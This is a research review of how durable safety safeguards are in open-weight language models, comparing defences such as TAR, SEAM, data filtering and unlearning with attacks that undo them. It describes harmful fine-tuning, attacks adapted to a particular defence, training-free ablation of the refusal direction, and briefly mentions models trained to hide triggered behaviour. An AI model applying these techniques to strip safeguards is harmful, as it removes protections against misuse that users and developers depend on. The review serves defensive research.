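$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[\ell\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{refusals}}\left[\ell\right]$$

$\ell$ is the ordinary training loss. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}$ makes harmful answers less likely, so an attacker needs more training steps to undo the change, which gives the attack more opportunity to damage the model. SEAM takes a logarithm of this term to keep it from overwhelming the others. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse the same requests, and without it the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing. When Wang and colleagues left out $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}$, attacks no longer damaged the model, which confirms that this term causes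 the damage.

In one test, researchers trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked the model with examples from seven others. In each pair of results, the first number is a harmfulness score and the second is average accuracy on general tests.

| Attack | Undefended Llama 2 7B | With SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 / 50.2 | 1.5 / 47.7 |
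| Third | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 / 48.8 | 0.0 / 33.7 |
| Strongest | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

The defence worked as intended under strong attacks. But elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if it scores above 10 for harmfulness and above 30 for ability, and by that standard the weakest attack narrowly succeeded. They tried several attacks adapted to the defence but left the most worrying kind for future work, in which an attacker would pursue a harmful task while deliberately protecting the model's other abilities.

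Both methods optimise for an outcome, and neither requires knowing how a model gets from a harmful request to a refusal. TAR's loss specifies how the model should behave after an attack, and SEAM's specifies how two gradients should relate. SEAM's designers understand how their trap works, whereas no one understands how a layer swap works, but they didn't need to understand refusal to build it.

### Why durability claims fail on re-testing

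Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two safeguards, TAR and representation noising, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They used the models the safeguards' designers had released and only the kinds of attack the designers claimed the safeguards could resist. Small changes to the test reversed the results.

The simplest change Qi and colleagues made was to repeat the attacks. The original code for representation noising always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order, so they shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the best run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. They also repeated three of the biosecurity attacks on TAR. The original results put two of these near chance and the third at about 45%, but the best of five runs exceeded 60% for all three.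 The published figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the original tests were accurate but included too few runs.

Switching to a widely used training program and making minor adjustments to the fine-tuning each made the attacks more reliable. Even without tampering, an early TAR model's score on the biosecurity questions rose from near 25% in the standard test format to above 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

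Qi and colleagues also object to how the TAR results were averaged. Of the 28 biosecurity attacks in the version they examined, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used the kind of fine-tuning that Tamirisa and colleagues had found to break the defence, so the most effective attack barely affected the average.

Neither representation noising nor TAR had removed what it was supposed to remove. Fine-tuning the model with representation noising on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. The TAR model largely regained its biosecurity knowledge after training on text that TAR's designers had chosen as safe to keep.

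Qi and colleagues noticed that the attacks TAR defeated became unstable almost immediately, and suspected that the defence depended on this. They designed an attack that avoided the instability, and it consistently recovered the suppressed knowledge. The earlier attacks had been generic, but a real attacker can study a particular defence and adapt to it. How TAR's protection worked became clear only when outsiders investigated, which broadly fits the worry about opaque modifications. But its designers' lack of insight may not have been the decisive problem, since simply repeating the original attacks also broke it.

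### Every model in TamperBench gave way

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to make such tests comparable. They subjected 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal activations. For every pair of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 configurations. The researchers kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its original value.

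This limit matters because a badly damaged model can comply with every request and still be of little use. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which has another AI model grade answers to harmful requests. A refusal scores 0, and a compliant answer scores up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing it is. The result is an average over many requests, so 0.74 doesn't mean that the model complied 74% of the time. The grader judges how an answer reads, not whether its instructions would work.

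Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. Unprotected models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack, which also failed. TAR did best of the five, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before tampering it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and with a more lenient grader it scored 24%.

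TAR's benefit looks larger by another measure. When Hossain and colleagues scored the answers with a second StrongREJECT grader, TAR averaged 0.41 across the malicious attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76. The worst case is still the better guide to what a determined attacker can achieve, but the average gives some indication of how long that attacker may have to search for an attack that works.

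The designers of ReFAT, another of the hardened models, simulated the removal of the refusal direction during training, using one of the better understood mechanisms in this field. ReFAT still scored above 0.74, like the defences that make no use of such knowledge. This is reasonable evidence that failure is not peculiar to opaque safeguards, but it is poor evidence that understanding makes no difference, because when an attack defeats every defence, the test cannot show which was stronger.

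Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Four of the seven left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. One of these was SDD, which, like SEAM, tries to degrade the answers of a model that someone has trained on harmful material. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability without preventing most of the harm.

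Weaker attacks did reveal differences between the defences. The researchers shortened the fine-tuning and made only 2% of its data harmful, then tuned two of the defences against that attack. One of them, Booster, cut Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but cut the score of the base version of Llama 3 8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

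A smaller trial suggests that a model's size does not protect it. Harmful fine-tuning brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93. *TamperBench* did not include SEAM or any model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous material.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are both designed against attackers who fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests both defenses against two well-known attacks that involve no training, one of which targets the refusal direction. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to three standard sets of requests, before any attack and under whichever was most effective, one of the two attacks or both combined.

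| | Ordinary model | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 86% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 28% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 99% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 98% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 38% |

When smaller models are included, Kuo and colleagues summarise the effect as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. TAR held up better than SEAM, though the HarmBench results are doubtful. TAR's failure rate on that test was already 29% before any attack, and elsewhere the paper reports 77% for an attack listed at 33% in this comparison. TAR also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test more, from 68% to 47%, while SEAM reduced it to 63%.

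The success rates for the attack on the refusal direction are best-case figures for the attacker, because they count a request as a success if any of up to 96 variants worked on it. With a single variant chosen in advance, the success rate on BeaverTails was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

In Kuo and colleagues' tests, SEAM gave little protection against fine-tuning, the attack it was designed to resist. Fine-tuning attacks succeeded 73.4% of the time on the SEAM model, 76.6% on the ordinary model and 50.4% on the TAR model. Kuo and colleagues trained both defences themselves and used different data for SEAM than Wang and colleagues had, so their version of SEAM may have been weaker than the original.

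They also proposed a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates an attack during training, in this case the removal of the refusal direction. Adding ART to SEAM or TAR generally cut the success of training-free attacks by about 10 to 20 percentage points. ART alone had a larger effect on one small model, Gemma 3 1B, where success fell from 93% to 49%, though the model also began to refuse 11% of harmless requests. ART also helped against the other training-free attack, which doesn't target the refusal direction. Used alone on Llama 3.1 8B, however, it gave no protection against fine-tuning.

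*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with three other models. One had a self-destructive safeguard, and another had safety built into its original training. Attacks that required no training substantially increased harmful answers, so the paper recommends that developers test at the level of prompts, internal activations and weights before releasing a model.

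### What is it worth to slow an attacker down?

Defenders of this research can reply that an imperfect safeguard still has value if it makes misuse slower or more expensive. Qi and colleagues accept that these defences may do so in some cases. They compare them with safes, which are rated for limited protection. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a set of common tools for 15 minutes. Developers could make similarly limited claims, such as protection against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. Such protection would be useful, and the results for weakened attacks suggest it is easier to achieve than stopping a determined attacker.

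The comparison with safes is limited because a burglar has to open each safe separately, while a single tampered model can be shared with everyone. The effort required of the first successful attacker therefore matters most. Delaying that attacker can still be valuable if it gives others time to prepare, or if few people have both the skill and the motive to be the first to remove the safeguards.

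Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a definition that fits this situation. Slightly simplified, the resistance of a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$\tau(\theta) = \min_{a \in A}\; \min\left\{\, t : \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_t^{a}) \le \epsilon \,\right\}$$

where $\theta_t^a$ is the model after $t$ steps of attack $a$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is its loss on the harmful task. The attack has succeeded once that loss falls to $\epsilon$. A model that takes 500 steps to break under one attack and 20 under another has a resistance of 20, however many slower attacks the tester adds to the list. Rosati and colleagues note that the definition can also require the attacked model to remain useful, and that anything the attacker does to prepare the weights needs counting separately.

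The number of training steps an attack needs is an unreliable measure of resistance, though. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of a model's weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged. A typical attack then took 225 steps, instead of 125, to reach a set accuracy on dangerous questions. A comparison model, whose developers had filtered the subject out of its training data, took 150. The rescaling had removed no knowledge, yet it made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fundamental limits on defences that slow training down, and points researchers towards cryptography and changes to model design instead.

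*Deep Ignorance* (2025) points out that anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more for little extra money. The same paper suggests that good training data may be a bigger obstacle, requiring perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert effort. This obstacle applies mainly to teaching a model something it doesn't know. When the model still has the ability, as it did in most of these tests, unrelated or harmless data can be enough.

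Money would be a better unit, because it can cover data, computing power, expert time and failed attempts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) already estimates how many dollars an attacker would expect to spend before finding a widely effective jailbreak. The equivalent for tampering would be the lowest cost of reaching a chosen level of harmfulness while keeping a chosen level of general ability. The price of the attacker's alternatives caps this figure. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already public, even a very durable safeguard adds almost nothing to the cost of misuse.

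Two safeguards that both eventually fail could differ greatly in how much they cost to undo. An opaque modification might cost $50 to undo and a better understood one $50,000, or the reverse, but a test that records only whether the attacker eventually succeeded would give them the same score.

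## Does understanding a mechanism help developers build safeguards that last?

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this directly in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They changed the same facts in the same models with the same kind of training, and varied only which parts of the network the training could alter. In one version, they chose those parts based on an account of how a model recalls facts. In the others, they used an automatic score, a random choice or no restriction. They then retrained the edited models to see how much of the original knowledge came back.

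### Looking up a fact and extracting it

Earlier research divides a model's work on a prompt such as "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of" into two stages. During lookup, MLPs in the early layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream at the athlete's name. During extraction, later attention heads and MLPs carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word.

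MLPs suit lookup because they work a little like a dictionary. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, write an MLP's output as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i$$

The number $m_i(x)$ measures how strongly the input $x$ matches a pattern the MLP has learned, and $v_i$ is the vector that a match adds to the residual stream. For example, one pattern might match LeBron James and add a vector for basketball, though in practice a fact usually involves many patterns.

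Suppose the residual stream had one number for basketball and one for baseball, and lookup wrote (5, 1). Extraction picks the larger number, so the model answers "basketball". A developer could change extraction so that (5, 1) produces "baseball". But (5, 1) is still in the stream, and a multiple-choice question may use a different extraction route that still produces "basketball". If the developer instead changes lookup to write (1, 5), both routes produce "baseball".

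Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers for sports facts by training probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations at each layer. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup mechanism. This probing method works only when there are few possible answers. For CounterFact, a more varied set of facts, they first found the components that directly affect the final answer, then the MLPs that affect it through those components.

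Most automatic methods ignore the difference between the two stages and score each part by its effect on the output. In causal tracing, researchers blur the subject's name with random noise, restore the original activations in one place, and measure how far the right answer recovers:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of a sentence about the Space Needle. Adding noise to the name reduced this to 0.001. If restoring one layer brought the probability back to 0.5, that layer's effect would be 0.54, the share of the lost probability recovered. The score would be the same whether the layer retrieved the city or only helped turn it into a word.

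### What came back after retraining

In the sports tasks, Guo and colleagues used 1,567 athletes. They either assigned a wrong sport to 16 or 64 of them or changed every athlete in one sport to golf. In the other tasks, they replaced the answers to 16 or 64 CounterFact facts. The training rewarded the new answers, correct answers about everything else, and good predictions of ordinary text. The lookup, output-based and random selections all contained the same number of weights.

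In the relearning test, each edited model was retrained on the right answers for half of the changed facts and tested on the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so if the untaught answers return, the edit probably only hid them.

When the edits changed facts about individual athletes, retraining recovered about 20% of the lost information after lookup edits, and as much as 63% after edits to parts chosen by causal tracing. Lookup edits also carried over to a new format, multiple-choice questions, where models with these edits gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than the alternatives.

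A related experiment shows the format problem in more detail. The training made models forget who plays basketball, without supplying a new answer. The table gives accuracy after training different parts of the network. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 25%.

| Weights changed | Basketball players, original wording | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge |
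|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

Editing the weights identified by attribution patching could suppress the facts completely in the original wording, but the model still got most of them right as multiple-choice questions. Training the whole model did far better, coming within nine points of the lookup edit.

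The differences between methods were smaller on other tasks. When Guo and colleagues changed every athlete in one sport to golf, the methods performed about equally, though lookup edits did slightly better on multiple choice. Retraining then brought back all the answers, whichever weights they had edited. A model that relearns half of the basketball players can reasonably infer the sport of the rest, so this recovery isn't a sign that the edits failed. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% under any method. The relearning result therefore depends on a single task.

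The answer also depends on what lookup editing is compared with. The 63% figure is for causal tracing. In the full results for the same task, Guo and colleagues describe editing the whole model, all of its MLPs or random parts as "competitive" with lookup editing. Using knowledge of the mechanism clearly beat relying on causal tracing's misleading score, but it had a much smaller advantage over training the whole model, which requires no such knowledge.

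### Why the output is a poor guide

Guo and colleagues think output-based scores favour extraction because its parts affect the answer strongly and directly, while lookup is more spread out. The weights each method selected for editing 16 CounterFact facts mostly fit this explanation. Attribution patching selected 60% of the extraction MLPs' weights and 9% of the lookup weights, while causal tracing selected 30% and 36%. An edit confined to mostly extraction weights may change little of what the early layers write into the residual stream, whereas training the whole model can change both stages. After the output-based edits, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy.

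Hase and colleagues had already questioned whether causal tracing helps with editing. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, then overwrote each fact at various layers using ROME, an editing method whose default layers come from causal tracing. If tracing finds the right place to edit, a fact should be easier to overwrite at the layers where its tracing effect is large.

Hase and colleagues found no such pattern. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect for the particular fact raised this only to 94.8%. At the layer ROME normally uses, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. For the other kinds of edit they tried, including erasing and strengthening facts, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

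They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit in one layer could override information from another. Where a fact is stored and where to edit it would then be separate questions. But they measured only whether an edit took hold, not whether it survived retraining. An edit that overrides a fact stored elsewhere is the kind that retraining might undo, so their results are compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that the location of an edit affects its durability.

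Guo and colleagues' evidence has limits as a guide to safeguards. The sport an athlete plays is a single association with a one-word answer, while a dangerous ability may involve thousands of connected facts, along with skills that don't resemble looking up a fact. Locating the mechanism also required human judgement. The researchers chose the lookup layers from a curve of probe accuracy, and left out some attention heads that also seemed to affect the predicted sport. They tested models with seven to nine billion parameters, and it isn't obvious that anyone could do the same analysis by hand for a much larger model or a broad subject such as virology.

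### Knowing exactly where the knowledge is

Lee and colleagues later removed the guesswork by choosing which weights would store the knowledge. They picked a random 10% of the MLP vectors $v_i$ in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and let only those change while the models learned facts about invented authors. They then ran four unlearning methods twice, once on the vectors that held the facts and once on an equally large random set of other vectors.

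Knowing the true location made no reliable difference. With one method on Llama, a combined score for forgetting the target facts and keeping others was 0.619 at the true location and 0.625 elsewhere, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues also tested three existing ways of finding the right vectors, and all three did worse than a random choice. The experiment shows that knowing the location doesn't help make a model forget, but not whether it makes the forgetting last, because they didn't retrain the models afterwards.

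Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with one and seven billion parameters, then tested whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none of the three existing methods scored above about 0.52 for email addresses in the smaller model. A version told which weights held the details scored 0.915. To test whether the forgetting lasted, Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on other people's details. The models treated with this version leaked the fewest of the supposedly forgotten addresses.

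The version with the true location used gradient difference, a simple method that ruined Llama 3 in Che and colleagues' tests without removing the dangerous knowledge. That makes its success here more striking, though forgetting an email address is a much smaller task. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, the best existing method resisted relearning equally well without finding the right weights. Boglioni and colleagues' comparison also doesn't separate the effect of where changes were made from that of the training objective, because the competing methods differed in both. Repeating Lee and colleagues' random-location control with a relearning test would separate the two effects.

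Several other papers suggest that relearning draws on whatever an edit missed. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) points out that most erasure methods target MLPs and overlook the vectors that represent individual tokens at the start of the network. Editing these vectors as well lowered regained accuracy by up to 33%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also targets the weaker components of a model's internal representations, which lowered accuracy after relearning for two unlearning methods on three datasets. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) aims for finer control by splitting each MLP vector into interpretable features and deleting only those that encode the unwanted concept.

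These are reasons to think better maps of a model could lead to more durable edits. But a map can go out of date as training changes the network, a problem *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines. Ordinary tests of a model's answers won't reveal a bad map, because the model can stop giving an answer while keeping the vectors that encode it. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* for inspecting the parameters as well as the behaviour.

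None of this work fully explains a safeguard. Knowing which weights hold an email address is at best the middle degree of understanding, and the researchers in these experiments knew only because they had put the address in those weights.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main evidence that a safeguard can last even when developers don't understand the mechanism behind it. The study trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and restored the harmless ones to the training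 data. The full two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The unfiltered model scored about 50% on a standard set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second test, and their general abilities showed no decline. On the multiple-choice version, they still scored better than chance, and circuit breaking (called representation rerouting in Che and colleagues' tests) suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did.

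Tampering reversed that order. The researchers fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than in any of the earlier studies they compared. The filtered models resisted over ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly made circuit breaking stop working. This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned the biology knowledge and that the others still had it.

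*Deep Ignorance* leaves the question of what such ignorance looks like inside a network to future work, and notes that little research exists on it. The filter's designers needed to know which documents teach the subject, but not how the model works internally.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that a search tool retrieves. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Filtering also seems to do little against harmful tendencies, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests. The researchers suspect that these tendencies depend less on precise knowledge from a small set of documents that could be filtered out.

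The size of the advantage is also disputed. Rosati and colleagues used the models from *Deep Ignorance* for the rescaling experiment in which an unfiltered model looked more resistant than a filtered one. But their attacks lasted 293 steps, far short of 10,000, and even at its fastest the filtered model scored 54% on new questions, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one. The experiment doesn't show that the filtered model had the knowledge all along.

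Later work has made filtering more selective and durable but still hasn't explained the result. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports that this works better as models grow. It also warns that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained against the removed material. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and took one step of gradient ascent on some of those documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took to bring each model to the level of an unfiltered one.

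| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression raised the amount of retraining needed to undo it about twentyfold, with little loss of general performance. Unlearning the same subject after training barely helped. But by the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model's results on medical questions had converged with those of a model trained with token-level filtering.

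### Explained or not, removed or not

The table places four kinds of safeguard by whether anyone can explain them and whether they remove the ability.

| | Ability left intact | Ability removed or never formed |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism at least partly explained** | Refusal-direction edit: no published attempt to remove one, but ordinary refusals that use the same direction are easy to remove | Fact-lookup edit: about 20% of the lost information returned after retraining |
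| **Mechanism unexplained** | Layer swap: no published attempt to reverse one | Data filtering: resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning |

Safeguards seem to last longer when they remove a model's harmful ability. Data filtering is among the least explained of these methods but has some of the best evidence of durability, while ordinary refusals are better understood and easy to remove. If lack of explanation were the main cause of weakness, we would expect refusals to last longer than data filtering.

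These four cases can't settle the question, partly because two of them haven't been tested directly. Readers of the left-hand column have to assume that a refusal-direction edit would fail the way ordinary refusals do, and that a layer swap would fail like other kinds of safety fine-tuning. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the comparison needs measurements.

The two tested cases aren't comparable with each other either, since one involved retraining on a few dozen athletes and the other 10,000 steps on biology papers. Even for filtering, the figures vary widely between experiments. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up with unfiltered ones after about 100,000 tokens, while *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance up to 300 million tokens. The experiments differ in subject, model size and the level that counts as recovery.

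The columns are also partly circular. With filtering, researchers know independently that the material was mostly absent. With an edit to a finished model, the usual evidence that an ability is gone is that it doesn't come back, so it is unsurprising if "removed" abilities prove durable. Guo and colleagues' probes help because they test for the old fact directly, but a probe can miss information stored in a form it wasn't trained to detect.

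Filtering is also more expensive and larger in scale than the other three, because it shapes every weight throughout training and can't be applied to an existing model without retraining it from scratch. A developer who wants to keep a finished model can't use filtering, and may need to understand the mechanism to remove an ability at all. Understanding would then matter because it helps developers reach the right-hand column, even if it doesn't make the safeguard more durable once they are there.

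One experiment fills three of the four cells under the same conditions. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and set aside some attention heads and MLP units for biology. Text labelled biology could update only those weights. On text labelled ordinary, they switched the biology weights off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the biology weights to zero and measured how much biology text it took to restore the knowledge to the level of a normally trained model.

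| Method | What developers know about the change | State of the knowledge | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved weights, deleted | Where the knowledge was | Removed | 92 million tokens |
| Strict data filtering | Only what the data left out | Never formed | 92 million tokens |
| Weaker data filtering | Only what the data left out | Mostly never formed | 85 million tokens |
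| Unlearning with RMU | Only how it was trained | Probably hidden | 13 million tokens |

The sevenfold difference in durability here came from removing the knowledge, not from knowing where it was stored. Knowing the location helped in another way. For any given level of general performance, deleting reserved weights removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, because text that the labelling had missed still tended to update those weights. However, this method made training about 6% less efficient.

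That fits several of these studies, in which knowing how a model arranges its knowledge mainly helps developers remove some of it without damaging the knowledge nearby. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. Models that represented different subjects more separately lost less of what they were meant to keep. Less damage could indirectly make safeguards more durable, since developers could remove more before the model stopped being useful.

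Shilov and colleagues' models are tiny, and knowing where a model stores knowledge is much less than knowing how it uses that knowledge. Their experiment also doesn't include a well-understood safeguard that leaves the knowledge in place. A refusal-direction edit would be the natural candidate, but it would need a different measure of recovery, because a model that refuses to discuss biology still has its biology knowledge and doesn't need to relearn it.

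## Do attackers gain more than defenders from understanding a safeguard?

When researchers publish how a safeguard works, people who want to remove it can read the findings too. The argument that attackers gain more starts from the idea that they can target a mechanism once it has been located. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of models, gives the example of a published analysis that identifies the mechanism behind refusals. Attackers could then write requests that fail to activate it. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), which found a "safety detector" inside a model that checks software for security holes, similarly warns that attackers could write vulnerable code that gets past the detector.

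The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people already have, so a weakness that someone finds after release remains in all of them.

Attackers also move second. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, model this as a game in which the developer publishes the weights, and attackers then study them and choose whatever works best. Leaving out the costs on each side, the developer has to solve

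$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta}\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}:\; U(\theta,a) \ge \tau} A(\theta, a)$$

Here $\theta$ is the published set of weights, and $A(\theta,a)$ is the share of harmful requests the model answers after attack $a$. $U(\theta,a)$ measures how useful the model is after the attack, and $\tau$ is the least usefulness an attacker will accept. Because an attacker needs only one attack in the set $\mathcal{A}$ to work, the developer has to choose weights that withstand all of them.

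Suppose a developer can choose between two safeguards, and two attacks exist. The table gives the share of harmful requests the model would answer in each case.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| First safeguard | 10% | 60% |
| Second safeguard | 30% | 40% |

A developer who knows only about attack A will choose the first safeguard and expect a failure rate of 10%. If someone publishes attack B after the release, the rate rises to 60% and stays there. A developer who had known about attack B beforehand would have chosen the second safeguard, with a worst case of 40%. So the same finding can help a model that isn't public yet and harm one that is, unless attackers would have discovered attack B by themselves.

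### Why an explanation may add little for attackers

The main reply is that attackers don't need to understand a safeguard to undo it. Fine-tuning image generators on pictures of a dog brought back concepts that had been erased, and ten unrelated examples were enough to restore much of what one language model had supposedly unlearned. If a safeguard already fails against someone who knows nothing about it, explaining how it works shouldn't make matters much worse.

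Developers, by contrast, often have to guess at a repair, because testing can show that a safeguard failed without showing why. Barez and colleagues expect studies of models' internals to remain indispensable in the near term, partly because they can reveal problems that tests of behaviour miss. In their example, researchers trained models to hide harmful behaviour until a trigger appeared. Standard tests missed the behaviour, but researchers could detect it from the models' activations. Chhabra and colleagues similarly traced the loss of refusals after fine-tuning to a weaker signal from earlier layers, which no test of the model's answers would have shown.

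But researchers can also find out why a safeguard fails without tracing anything inside the model. Qi and colleagues found a weakness in TAR by noticing that the attacks it defeated became unstable. Barez and colleagues accept that better training may eventually make internal analysis less necessary.

Both sides can agree that the same knowledge is useful for attack and defence. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) makes this point about knowing which internal circuits lead to harmful behaviour. They disagree about how much attackers and defenders could already do without that knowledge. The reply above relies on the assumption that attackers who can already fine-tune a model gain nothing important from a method that takes fewer resources, and that assumption has been tested.

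### What happened after researchers published the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues announced the refusal direction in a 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, shortly before their paper came out. They had set out to trace the whole circuit behind refusal, but found only its rough outline and learned little from it, so they looked for a direction instead. The direction they found let them remove refusals by editing a model's weights, without any training.

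Arditi and colleagues explained in their post why they thought it was acceptable to publish their method. Other researchers had already shown that cheap fine-tuning could undo a chat model's safety training. The developers of every chat model in the study had also published the version from before safety training, although that version is a poor substitute for a model that follows instructions. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method was simpler and cheaper than earlier ones, but concluded that disclosing it added no new risk. They hoped the finding would inform decisions about publishing more powerful models and motivate stronger safeguards.

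One commenter doubted that people who wanted to remove refusals, and didn't care how, would end up choosing this method over carefully tuned fine-tuning. A member of the research team agreed that it probably wasn't a qualitative improvement, but thought it might suit people who lacked the memory or computing power to train a model. Another commenter took the excited reception as a sign that the method let people do something new, or do it faster.

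In a later review, one of the project's supervisors counted about 5,000 models on Hugging Face whose names advertise a variant of the technique, three of them with more than 100,000 downloads. At the time of publication, the supervisor had reasoned that anyone who really cared would just fine-tune a model, and that one such person could supply everyone else. "I was wrong on that one", the supervisor wrote in the review, because there was real demand. The supervisor's best guess is that the method spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it.

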